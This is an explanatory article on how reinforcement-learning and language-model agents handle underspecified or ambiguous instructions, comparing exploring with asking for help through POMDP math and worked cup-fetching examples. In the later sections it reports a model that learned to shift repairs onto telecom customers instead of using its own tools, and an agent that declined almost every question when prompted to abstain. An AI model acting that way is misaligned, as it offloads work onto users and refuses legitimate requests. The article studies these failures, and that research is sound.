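# Underspecified and Ambiguous Language Instructions for Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Exploring and Asking for Help

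## Why an instruction can leave the target open, and what an agent can do about it

A language-conditioned agent is a robot or program that chooses its actions based on what it observes and a sentence from a person. The sentence might be an errand such as "bring the cup", a description of a route through a building, or a request to change a piece of software. Researchers often build such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the learned rule that maps what it has seen and heard to its next action. Much of the work takes place in simulated homes and is called vision-and-language navigation. In their survey of the field, *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022) describe the task as an exchange between an agent, its environment and an oracle that can answer the agent. The oracle may be a person,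 but in simulation it is usually a program that answers from information the agent cannot see, such as the map of the house.

An instruction can fail to settle what the agent should do. Suppose a person says "bring the cup" in a home with four cups, and the agent has not yet seen most of the home. The cup the person wants is the target, and the other three are distractors, which are unwanted objects of the same category. The instruction is underspecified because it omits information the agent needs to identify the target object, place or route. It is also ambiguous because it fits two or more possible targets in the actual surroundings. An instruction can be underspecified without being ambiguous. If the only cup in the home is behind a closed door, "bring the cup" fits one object but omits where it is.

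### Ways an instruction falls short

An instruction most plainly leaves its target open when several objects could match it. In REVERIE, a benchmark listed by Gu and colleagues, the agent walks through several rooms and has to pick out the object in a human-written instruction from multiple candidates. Those instructions include a description to help the agent choose, which a speaker who says only "the cup" leaves out.

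Other instructions name an object but not its location. Gu and colleagues call an instruction fine-grained when it gives the route step by step, and coarse-grained when it gives little more than the goal, as in "go to X", where X is a room or an object. With a coarse-grained instruction, the agent has to work out the path. Even when the agent reaches the right room, the object may be out of sight, like a spoon in a drawer.

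Step-by-step routes also have gaps. *Just Ask* (2019) describes a robot that is on its way to fetch a wallet from a bed and is told to walk through the doorway, but two doors are in view. The paper also points to steps in existing navigation data such as "walk a bit", which give no distance, so the agent could stop at many points along the floor. In an example from *Active Visual Information Gathering for Vision-Language Navigation* (2020), the phrase "past the large table and chairs" matched the view in both directions. The wrong direction looked slightly better because the opening words, "Go straight", did not match the way the agent was facing.

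*What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) separates directional ambiguity, which concerns the path, from docking ambiguity, which concerns where to stop. It scores both on a scale where a lower score means the ambiguity had a more severe effect. Directional scores averaged 51.7 in failed runs and 77.3 in successful runs, and docking scores were 17.7 points lower in failed runs. The paper concludes that ambiguity directly raises the likelihood of failure, but the scores only show an association. A confusing building could lead to a poor description and also cause the agent to get lost.

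People also leave out actions that they expect the reader to infer, and this is so common that they hardly notice it. *Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) describes MARCO, an agent built to follow people's written route instructions. When MARCO carried out only the stated actions, it succeeded on 28% of trials. The writers had left out actions such as turning to face a corridor before walking down it. People had rated many of these incomplete instructions highly, so bad writing cannot explain the omissions.

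Work on software agents classifies these gaps more abstractly. *AM-Bench* (2026) distinguishes a task's goal, context and constraints, each of which can be ambiguous or missing, giving six conditions. In the cup errand, an ambiguous goal leaves open which cup to bring, missing context omits where the kitchen is, and a missing constraint omits that the glass cup must not go in the dishwasher. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) reserves "ambiguity" for expressions that have several meanings in the language itself, and calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine one course of action. It adds that a request can be underspecified in one context and well specified in another. In a household, for example, whether "bring the cup" is specific enough depends on how many cups there are.

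### Why speakers leave things out

Fully describing one cup among four, including where it is and how to get there, would take several sentences that most listeners don't need. *ACCORD* (2026) observes that people rely on implicit assumptions and shared knowledge about their surroundings, and rarely spell out the objects, constraints and steps that a request involves. A housemate who has watched the speaker drink from the blue cup for years doesn't need to be told the colour, but an agent that arrived this morning does. The speaker may also not realise that the request is ambiguous, because someone looking at the only cup on the table has no reason to think of the three in the cupboard.

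Sometimes the speaker does not have the missing information. Gu and colleagues note that a human instructor may not know the detailed route. A visitor may want a cup without knowing where the host keeps them, and a manager may send a robot to a floor the manager has never visited. Asking these speakers for directions would not help. A simulated oracle has the complete map, so experiments that use one can overstate how much a real speaker could help.

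### What looking can settle and what only the speaker can

Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, give a robot the task of locating "the barrel with the hazardous content" in an area it has never seen. It does not know where the barrels are or what will mark one as hazardous. The robot builds a map from colour and depth images as it moves and picks out three places that might hold a barrel. One turns out on inspection to be something else. Tarps cover the other two. The robot pulls the tarps off, reads the signs underneath and finds that one of the barrels contains dangerous chemicals. The instruction was badly underspecified, yet nobody had to ask the speaker anything, because the missing information was a fact about the world and exploration could supply it. Exploration here means moving and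 looking in order to gain information during a task. (In reinforcement learning the word often refers to trying out actions during training, which is a different matter.)

CLUE uses a large language model to propose what might be relevant, has the robot check those proposals by exploring, and revises them. In fifteen tasks across three real environments, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot succeeded more than four times as often with CLUE as with a language-model planner that got no feedback from its surroundings. Methods that first built a map with descriptions and then queried it reached about a third of CLUE's success rate. A description written before the task is known is unlikely to record that a tarp is worth lifting. Fifteen tasks is a small test, and the researchers assumed that the robot's camera would reveal everything a task required once the robot looked in the right place,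 moving objects out of the way if necessary.

If an instruction could refer to any of four cups, the agent can find and examine them all and still not know which one the speaker wants, because the missing information is about the speaker's intent. The agent should then ask a clarification question, which is a question about what the speaker wants. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a robot sent to get fruit asks whether the person wants the banana in the refrigerator or the apple on the table. Good questions about intent often depend on some exploration beforehand, since the robot could offer those two options only because it already knew about both fruits.

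The agent that could not choose a direction past the table and chairs scouted both ways and compared what it found with the later steps of the instruction. Only one direction fitted them, so scouting settled the choice. In the wallet example, if both doors led to bedrooms with a wallet on the bed, scouting would have confirmed the ambiguity but not resolved it.

An answer can also replace search. In one setting that Gu and colleagues describe, an agent that is unsure of its next step, such as how to enter the kitchen, sends a help signal, and the oracle responds with "go left". This route help tells the agent where to go next but not which object the speaker prefers, and the agent could have found the kitchen alone, more slowly. An agent that requests route help at every junction will reach its destination very often, so its success rate, the share of episodes in which it completes the task,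 is weak evidence of whether it can search a house or recognise an ambiguous request.

Exploring can lengthen a robot's path, which takes time and wears out the robot, as Gu and colleagues point out, while asking questions interrupts a person. *To Ask or Not to Ask?* (2024) describes agents that, when given unclear instructions, get stuck, wander a long way before arriving, or never arrive. It contrasts an overconfident agent that rarely seeks help with an overcautious one that seeks it constantly. Judging which agent makes the larger mistake requires measuring uncertainty, information, and the burden of exploring or asking on a common scale.

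### The target as part of the hidden state

The usual tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models acting when part of the state is hidden. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018), a paper on robots that report to a human operator, defines a POMDP by six components: the possible states S, the actions A, the observations Ω, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a turns state s into s′, the probability O(s, o) of observing o in state s, and the reward R. The agent never sees s directly, so it keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it after every action and observation.

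An underspecified instruction fits this model if the target becomes part of the state. The state is then s = (x, g), where x is the physical situation (the layout of the home and the positions of the agent and each object) and g is the target. The speaker has fixed g before the agent moves, and the agent cannot see it. Ravichandran and colleagues use a more general version in which each task has a hidden set of goal states, so the robot must infer what counts as success. Their robot earns +1 for declaring itself finished in a goal state, −1 for doing so anywhere else, and 0 for every other step.

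Bayes' rule gives the new belief after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

(The observation has to depend on the action as well as the state here, since an answer depends on the question.) Walking into the next room changes x, because the agent is now somewhere else, and it usually changes the belief too. Asking a question leaves x and g exactly as they were. The sum over transitions drops out, and what remains is

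b′(x, g) ∝ P(answer | x, g, question) · b(x, g)

So a question is an action that costs something and changes only the belief.

The difference between facts about the world and facts about intent shows up in the same notation. What the camera sees depends on the physical situation and not on the speaker's thoughts. Looking can therefore change the agent's view of the target only by way of x:

P(g | o) = Σₓ P(g | x) · P(x | o)

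In the barrel task, P(g | x) is 1 for the barrel with the chemical sign and 0 for the others, so an agent that knows x also knows g. With four equally plausible cups, P(g | x) is 1/4 for each, and knowing x better does not change that. Many real cases lie in between. For example, a cup next to a freshly boiled kettle is more likely to be the one meant than a cup at the back of a cupboard. *ACCORD* argues that agents make too little use of the environment as evidence about what an underspecified request means.

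To compare possible looks and questions, researchers often use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

Four equally likely cups give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. Chitnis and colleagues define the information gain of an update as the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. An agent choosing what to do next does not know what it will observe, so it averages over the possibilities, and the result is the expected information gain:

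EIG(a) = H(b) − Σₒ P(o | b, a) · H(bₒ)

where bₒ is the belief after observing o. A single observation can make matters worse, as when an agent that was nearly sure of the only cup it had seen opens a cupboard and finds three more. The average over all possible observations is never negative.

It matters which distribution the entropy describes, because an agent that maximised information about the whole state would map the garage even if the errand didn't involve it. Chitnis and colleagues deal with a related problem by weighting the possible values so that some distinctions count more than others. For an errand, the simplest remedy is to measure the entropy of g alone, though even then information gain is not the same as reward.

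### Four cups in plain view

Suppose the agent can see all four cups and assigns each the same probability of being the one the speaker wants. Bringing the right cup gives a reward of 10, and bringing a wrong one gives 0. Asking a yes/no question that splits the candidates in half ("Is it one of the two on the table?") reduces the reward by c, and the speaker answers correctly.

| Plan | Chance of bringing the right cup | Expected reward | At c = 3 |
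|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ask one question, then guess | 1/2 | 5 − c | 2 |
| Ask two questions | 1 | 10 − 2c | 4 |

If each question subtracts 3 from the reward, the best plan is to ask twice. An agent that looks only one question ahead misses this plan. It compares guessing now (2.5) with asking once and then guessing (2), so it guesses. It makes this mistake at any penalty between 2.5 and 3.75. Both questions yield exactly one bit, but before penalties the first raises the expected reward by 2.5 and the second by 5. With eight cups the range is wider. Guessing is worth 1.25 and asking three questions is worth 10 − 3c, where c is the penalty per question. The short-sighted agent guesses at any penalty above 1.25, although asking is better up to about 2.9.

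Entropy is more useful for choosing between questions. The agent could instead ask about one cup at a time, beginning with "Is it the blue one?". If it then has to guess, its chance of being right is again one half (1/4 from a yes, plus 3/4 × 1/3 from a no), so one step ahead this question seems as good as the halving question. But its expected gain is only 0.81 bits, and asking about one cup at a time takes 2.25 questions on average to identify the target, against 2 for halving. At c = 3, the extra 0.25 questions reduce the agent's expected reward by 0.75.

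Whether asking is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong cup and on the agent's prior knowledge, which a designer might treat as details. With a penalty of 10 instead of 0, in the proportions of the reward that Ravichandran and colleagues use, guessing yields −5 on average, asking one question first yields −3, and asking two yields 4. Even the short-sighted agent then asks, as it would with any penalty above 2. Prior knowledge can make asking less worthwhile. If the agent has good reason to give one cup a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and a wrong cup has no penalty, guessing is worth 7, and at c = 3 no series of questions beats it.

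The value of asking also depends on the quality of the answers. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (2021), which covers agents that seek advice while they learn, treats that value as dependent on the learner's uncertainty, the quality of the teacher's advice and the cost of getting it. If each answer in the cup example is right 90% of the time, two questions lead to the right cup 81% of the time. At c = 3, asking is then worth 2.1, which is less than guessing, so the agent should guess.

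### Where the idea of asking came from

Reinforcement learners asked for help long before they took instructions in English. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) summarises a University of Massachusetts Amherst dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), which studied a student agent that asks a teacher for advice whenever its confidence in a state is low. The student estimates the total reward that will follow from each action, and asks when the gap between the best and worst estimates falls below a threshold. If it estimates 2.5 for each of four cups, the gap is zero, so it would ask. It would also ask if the speaker were happy with any of the four, since four estimates of 10 give the same gap. Torrey and Taylor computed the gap from the teacher's estimates and had the teacher use its limited advice in states where the gap is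 large, because the choice of action matters there. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared such rules on the game Pac-Man. The best teacher-initiated rule brought the student to an average of about 3,056 points after 200 training games, compared with about 2,688 for the next best rule of any kind, but it required the teacher to watch all the time. Clouse's student lacked skill, which it could also have gained by practice, whereas an agent can't learn by practice which cup this speaker wants today.

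Research on robot dialogue came closer to that problem. In *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (2012), Tellex, Thaker and colleagues noted that human language is ambiguous and that a robot may perceive much less of its surroundings than its human partner. They proposed choosing clarifying questions by an information-theoretic criterion and using the answers to disambiguate the command. Deits and colleagues developed the approach in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (2013), where the robot picks the question that most reduces the entropy over what the words of a command refer to. This gave the robot a way to choose what to ask, which Clouse's rule for when to ask did not cover. But it had no rule for when to ask. The robot asked its questions straight after the command, without considering whether to go and look first.

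### Four cups out of sight

In the next case, the agent has just come through the front door and cannot yet see any cups. Half of all homes contain one cup and half contain four, and the agent does not know which kind it is in. Surveying the home reveals every cup and carries a penalty of 2. After that, each yes/no question carries a penalty of 1. Alternatively, the agent can immediately ask the speaker an open question ("Which cup do you mean, and where is it?"). The answer identifies both the cup and its place, but the penalty is 5 because the question demands more of the speaker.

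If the agent surveys first and finds one cup, it brings that cup and ends with 10 − 2 = 8. If it finds four, it asks two questions and ends with 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The average is 7. Asking immediately always yields 10 − 5 = 5. Surveying first yields more because in half of all homes the agent learns that it doesn't need to ask anything.

The answer to the open-ended question tells the agent both which cup the speaker wants and how to reach it. If the speaker knew which cup but not where it was, the agent would also have to do the survey, and asking first would yield only 3.

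Different penalties can reverse this order. In general, surveying first yields 10 minus the survey penalty minus c, because half of the homes need two questions. Asking first yields 10 minus the penalty for the open question.

| Situation | Survey first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| Survey 2, yes/no question 1, open question 5 | 7 | 5 |
| The same, in a large house where the survey costs 5 | 4 | 5 |
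| The same as the top row, with a speaker close by, so that the open question costs 2 | 7 | 8 |
| The same as the top row, but every home has four cups and a yes/no question costs 2 | 4 | 5 |

No fixed rule such as "explore before asking" is right for all of these rows. Before searching, an agent needs some estimate of how much effort the search will take and what it is likely to find.

Arnob and Stein (2024), in *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty*, studied that estimate for navigation without language. Their simulated robot knows the coordinates of its goal but has only a partial map of a large office building. In one environment, a map room lies near the start but out of the way. The detour is worthwhile when the map is expected to save more travel than the detour adds. A planner that considered the value of information travelled 228 units on average,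 against 254 for a similar planner that ignored it. A baseline called Map-seeker, which as its name suggests goes for the map, averaged 258, so seeking information regardless of the detour was no better than ignoring its value. In another environment, a ring-shaped office, considering the value of information cut the average from 311 to 197.

The cup problem has few enough branches to solve by hand. In a real building, an exact solution would require the agent to consider every possible observation, its response to each, the observations that might follow, and so on. Arnob and Stein describe the time this takes as doubly exponential, which rules it out for long tasks. They instead trained a neural network to predict the value of revealing each unseen region. The training examples came from simulated buildings. The researchers had complete maps of these buildings, which the robot lacks when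 it has to decide, so they could calculate how much distance the robot would have saved by seeing a region earlier.

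## Why partly hidden surroundings make this hard for trained agents

The agent in the cup examples started with information about how many cups a home might contain, the penalty for each look and question, and how to revise its belief afterwards. A trained agent starts with none of this and has to learn a policy from examples or rewards. Partial observability, which means that the agent's observations do not reveal the full state of its surroundings, makes this learning harder in several ways.

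### The same words can be clear or ambiguous

Whether "bring the cup" is ambiguous depends on how many cups the home contains, so an agent that has just come in and seen one cup can't tell by rereading the instruction. If half of all homes have one cup and half have four, as in the earlier example, a program that judges ambiguity from the sentence alone gives the same answer in every home and is wrong in half of them.

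Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models that take both images and text can detect when they lack the information to answer a question. In the task, embodied question answering, an agent looks around a 3D home and answers a question about it. Earlier benchmarks mostly assumed that every question had an answer. The researchers showed videos of indoor scenes to 50 non-experts and collected 500 questions they might ask a robot. The videos did not support any answer to 32.4% of the questions.

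They then built a benchmark, AbstainEQA, from 1,636 answerable questions and 1,636 altered versions that an agent should decline to answer. The agent works from a fixed set of images in one setting and explores first in the other. The table gives abstention recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the agent declined) for the fixed setting.

| Reason to decline | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
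|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit | "What is on the white cabinet?", with several white cabinets in view | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| The question assumes something false | The material of a teddy bear that isn't there | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Only physical action would tell | The contents of a closed box | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
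| The images lack the evidence | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| All questions | | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

A closed box hides a fact about the world, whereas "the white cabinet" doesn't make clear which cabinet the speaker means. All six models did worse on the top two rows, where a person has the missing information, than on the two rows about hidden facts. None declined more than 11% of the questions that fitted several objects, which pose the same problem as the cup example. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

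Ambiguity also disrupted exploration. The 3D-Mem agent reached the target in 77.2% of episodes with clear questions and 61.4% with ambiguous ones, although the annotators kept the target objects the same. It processed an average of 36 frames with clear questions and 51 with ambiguous ones. In 100 successful episodes with GPT-4o, ambiguous wording shortened the route in 40 and lengthened it in 44. Questions that fitted several objects accounted for 18 of the shortened routes and 10 of the lengthened ones. Stopping early is particularly harmful with such questions, because an agent that stops at the first cup never learns that there are others.

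Wu and colleagues tried the usual ways of improving a model, with these results:

- Larger models generally abstained more reliably than smaller ones in the same family, but size did not predict much across families. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had a recall of 28.6%, above GPT-5.
- Warning Qwen2.5-VL-7B that a question might call for abstention raised its recall to 75.9%. But the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and its accuracy in deciding whether to answer stayed at about 60%. A more detailed prompt led one exploring agent to decline almost everything.
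- Step-by-step reasoning did not help. In the largest Qwen3-VL model tested, it lowered recall from 31.3% to 21.7%.
- Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples raised recall from 26.9% to 83.3% and accuracy from 59.6% to 86.5%.

Fine-tuning did not solve the problem, because the models relied on the wording of the questions instead of the images. Accuracy was 85.9% with random images in training and 86.5% with text alone, and a small text classifier reached 84.9%. The models had learned that words such as "who" tend to appear in unanswerable questions, and they gave the same reply to the same question in different scenes, even when only one scene contained the answer.

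The benchmark is partly at fault because its annotators made questions unanswerable by rewording them, which left clues in the wording. An instruction like "Bring the cup" contains no such clue. A stricter test would pair the same sentence with many scenes, so that whether to answer depended only on the scene.

### Cups and answers have to be remembered

Suppose the agent passes a blue cup in the kitchen, finds a red one in the study two hundred steps later, and asks which the speaker wants. The speaker says "the blue one". The blue cup is no longer in view, so the agent has to remember where it is. The agent also has to remember the answer on the walk back.

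A common shortcut is to give the policy only its last few observations. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, note that this worked well for Atari games, where the four most recent frames contain most of what a player needs. But some tasks require a longer memory. If the agent needs the last L steps to work out the hidden state, and never sees that state in training, the number of samples it needs can grow as A^L in the worst case, where A is the number of available actions. With four actions and a window of twenty steps, A^L is about a trillion.

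Arnob and Stein built a small environment that isolates the problem. A red or blue square lies around a corner, and its colour matches the hallway that leads to the goal. The robot has to make a detour to see the square, then use its colour to choose a hallway at a distant intersection, where the square is not visible. Their planner keeps an explicit map, so it retains the colour. The robot travelled 94 units on average with this planner, compared with 108 with a learned planner that did not account for the value of information and 134 with a planner that used no learning.

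Memory also determines how much an agent gains from its mistakes. If it may keep bringing cups until the speaker accepts one, an agent that remembers its failures needs 2.5 deliveries on average, while one that picks at random each time needs 4. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation either succeeds at once or brings the same wrong cup forever.

### A teacher that knows the answer never searches or asks

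Because learning from reward takes many trials, researchers often train a student agent to imitate a teacher. In a simulator, the teacher can be a program that reads the map and the target's identity and computes the shortest path. The map and the target's identity are called privileged information because the student doesn't have access to them.

Such a teacher walks straight to the right cup. It opens no wrong cupboards and asks no questions. Now put the student in front of four cups, each of which is the target in a quarter of the training episodes. The student sees the same scene and hears the same sentence each time, but the teacher reaches for a different cup. Imitation learning commonly penalises the student by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the teacher's action. The average penalty is

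−¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄)

and it is smallest when every p is 1/4. The student therefore brings the right cup 25% of the time. Always taking the blue cup would do equally well, because no rule that ignores the target can beat 25%. The trained student also gives asking a probability of zero, since the teacher never asked.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, named the discrepancy between the two policies the imitation gap. They proved that a student with enough capacity, trained perfectly, learns the average of what the teacher would do in all the situations that look the same to the student:

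π_student(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | s) | o]

Here o is what the student observes (including anything it remembers) and s is the full state. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls this kind of teacher "inimitable".

Copying the average of a teacher's actions can be worse than anything a sensible person would do. In one example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end and can see only a short distance. The best plan is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the teacher goes left in half the episodes and right in the rest, so the student takes each step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If that happens nine steps from the start, the random walk takes 81 steps on average to get that far.

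In their second example, Poisoned Doors, one safe door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code that the agent has to discover. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2, so it never uses the safe one. With four doors in all, a student that copies the teacher picks at random among the three without a code and averages −0.67. Asking about the cups is like entering the code, because each is the right choice only for an agent that lacks the teacher's knowledge. Imitating first and switching to learning from reward later makes matters worse, because the student must first unlearn its habit of opening the doors without a code.

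The researchers' remedy, ADVISOR, decides at each step how far to trust the teacher. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation and measures the distance d between that policy and the teacher. It then weights the two kinds of training loss:

loss = w · imitation loss + (1 − w) · reward loss, with w = e^(−αd)

The constant α sets how quickly the imitation weight w falls as d grows. Before the speaker names one of the four cups, the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's choice a probability of 1/4, so d is log 4 and w is (1/4)^α. At α = 4, w is about 0.004, and the student learns almost entirely from reward. Once the speaker has named the blue cup, the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher's choice, so d is near zero and the student imitates the teacher.

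On Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1. Pure imitation averaged −0.59, pure reinforcement learning 0, and the standard mixtures of the two did no better than −0.09. ADVISOR's advantage was less consistent in realistic simulated buildings. When the agent had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the agent had to find an object of a given category, which is closer to the cup errand, ADVISOR led reinforcement learning by 22.7% to 11.1% a tenth of the way through training but finished slightly behind, at 29.9% to 31.6%. The teachers in these experiments mostly computed shortest paths, and the researchers left language tasks to later work.

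Copying a privileged teacher is still a good method when the student can infer nearly everything the teacher sees. Song and colleagues measure how far the student falls short of this with the decodability error, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely state under the student's belief, averaged over episodes. They show that a student with an accurate belief loses at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. For a walking robot whose recent camera images reveal its posture, the sum may be small. With four equally likely cups, the error is 0.75 at every step until the speaker says more, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small loss.

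*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the gap without reinforcement learning. In its method, ASTEROID, the student acts first and the teacher then shows what to do from there. In a version with cups, the student brings the blue cup and the speaker rejects it. The teacher is given the target, so it goes to the red, green or white cup, depending on the episode. The student learns to spread its next choice over those three and avoid the blue one. After two rejections it chooses between two cups, and after three only one is left. The averaging that made the corridor student fail helps here, because the average covers only the possibilities that the student's history leaves open.

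Across eleven environments, ASTEROID earned about twice the reward of competing methods for the same amount of exploration. In robot manipulation, it needed up to about 100 times fewer training interactions than reinforcement learning. With ASTEROID, a robot that had to find a peg using only a wrist camera and then insert it succeeded about 78% of the time, compared with about 50% when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the control programs.

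However, a student trained with ASTEROID learns to search only by trying actions the teacher might take. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the student cannot reduce its uncertainty if gathering the hidden information requires other actions. The student could learn to bring one cup after another, but it would not learn to ask for help unless a designer gave the teacher explicit rules for when to do so.

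### Reward at the end rarely credits an early question

In principle, an agent can discover through reinforcement learning that asking helps, because it doesn't have to copy a teacher. But if the agent is rewarded only for bringing the right cup, asking leads to a reward only if the agent also understands the answer, finds the cup, picks it up and carries it back.

Suppose delivering the right cup earns 10, and an open question that identifies it costs c. Let u be the chance that the agent makes use of the answer (otherwise it guesses among four), and let k be the chance that it carries its chosen cup home. The question raises the chance of choosing correctly from 1/4 to 1/4 + ¾u, so asking changes the expected reward by

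10 · k · ¾u − c

With c = 1, the question is worth about +5.1 to a skilled agent (u = k = 0.9) and about −0.9 to a beginner (u = k = 0.1). Training therefore discourages the beginner from asking, and an agent that stops asking gets no practice in using answers. Even with no penalty for asking, the beginner would gain only 0.075 per episode, which is hard to detect among thousands of failures. Training on success alone failed in Ask-to-Act, a simulated household task in which a robot must find out which object a person wants.

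*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in learning to explore. A robot chef has no incentive to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a map shows where each bus goes. Two methods trained on final reward alone never learned to consult the map or try the buses, and walked to the goal instead.

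Their own method, DREAM, learns to explore and to do the task separately. One policy receives a compressed code derived from each training problem's identifying number, and learns to do the task without exploring. The compression discards details that don't help, such as the colour of the walls. A second policy learns to explore. At each step, it is immediately rewarded for how much the new observation helps predict the code, minus a small penalty, so it learns to seek information that matters for the task. DREAM learned to read the map. In a simplified problem, the researchers proved that its advantage in samples over end-to-end training grows exponentially with the number of steps. But DREAM gives the agent a whole episode to explore before the scored attempt begins, whereas a person waiting for a cup usually expects the robot to start fetching it right away.

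The same problem affects language models that learn to ask questions. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as questioning a simulated patient to reach a diagnosis. Reward went up during training, but the questions did not become more informative. To test how much the models relied on the answers, the researchers replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training, but only from 61.00 to 55.50 after it. The trained model depended less on what the patient told it and stuck more firmly to its first impression.

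The researchers trace this to two weaknesses that reinforce each other. A model that ignores answers gets no extra reward for asking good questions, and a model that asks poor questions gets no useful answers to learn from. To test the first claim, the researchers kept the questions the same but had a stronger system interpret the replies. Informative questions were then much more strongly linked to reward.

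AREW, the proposed fix, gives each step a crude mark of +1 for a question that drew out new information and −1 for one that did not. A similar mark records whether the model's confidence then moved towards the truth. Training shifts credit from the negative steps to the positive ones in the same episode and leaves the final reward unchanged. This raised a Qwen model's score from 18.3 to 80.3 on one preference-guessing task and from 50.5 to 61.3 on the diagnosis task. The marks only have to be better than chance on a weighted average. However, they require a training environment that can detect whether a reply contained anything new, and the confidence marks also use the correct answer, which is privileged information.

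In a telecom support task, the model trained on final reward alone found another shortcut, increasingly telling the customer to carry out repairs and using its own tools less. This brought early gains, but the model still struggled with problems that only the assistant could fix. AREW raised its average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same number of training steps.

### An unfamiliar home adds hidden state of its own

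Most tests of these agents use unseen environments, meaning buildings or scenes that did not occur in training. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this alone makes a task partially observable, even if the agent can see everything in front of it. Limited training leaves many accounts of how the world works consistent with what the agent has experienced. A test episode is then like a draw from those possibilities, with the agent not told which one it got. They call this an epistemic POMDP, because what is hidden comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. If the agent's prior assumptions are right, its expected performance at test time is

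J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where D is the training experience, M is one possible version of the world and J_M(π) is the reward the policy π would earn there.

Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to rely on maps and stop looking through windows. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if that happens more than 5% of the time, looking would have been better. A cup-fetching agent could go wrong in the same way. If it trained in twenty homes and learned from the decor which cup each speaker wanted, it would have had no reason to ask, and in the twenty-first home it would guess confidently instead of asking.

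Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the failure with an agent that labels pictures of clothing. The agent guesses a label, loses a point if it is wrong, and tries again with the same picture. When an agent trained with standard reinforcement learning mislabeled a new picture, it repeated the same guess indefinitely. It had learned to label the training pictures correctly, so it had never needed a second choice. Ruling out each label that proved wrong worked much better.

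Suppose the agent gives one of four cups a probability of 0.7 of being the right one and the others 0.1 each, and can keep trying until it succeeds. An agent that remembers which cups it has tried can go through them in order of likelihood, which takes 1.6 deliveries on average. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its beliefs, and needs about 3.2. An agent that always brings the most likely cup never succeeds in 30% of homes. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to every decision does not solve this in general, because an agent should vary its choices only where it is unsure.

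A method called LEEP approximates such behaviour by training four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalising each for straying from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. After training on 200 levels of each of four video games, LEEP beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard algorithm got worse on new mazes the longer it trained, and ended up performing worse on them than the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided that decline. However, four policies only crudely represent everything an agent might not know about a new building.

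## Imitating a teacher that knows when to ask: VNLA and HANNA

A student that only copies a shortest-path teacher never learns to ask for help, because that teacher never needs any. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) added a second teacher to show the agent when to ask. The success rates on its task, VNLA, and on the 2019 successor, HANNA, are out of date. Each agent was a small neural network that trained in less than a day on one graphics card, whereas many newer agents build on large pretrained models. The comparisons between ways of asking are still informative.

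### An errand with a limited number of requests

A VNLA agent starts at a random place in a 3D scan of a real building and receives an end-goal such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms". It has a camera but no map, and it isn't told its position. At each step it can turn or tilt the camera by 30 degrees, move forward, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within two metres of a pillow in a bedroom. The requester, who sets the end-goal, doesn't have to know the way. A separate advisor knows the building perfectly and is always available, but each request for help uses up part of the agent's budget.

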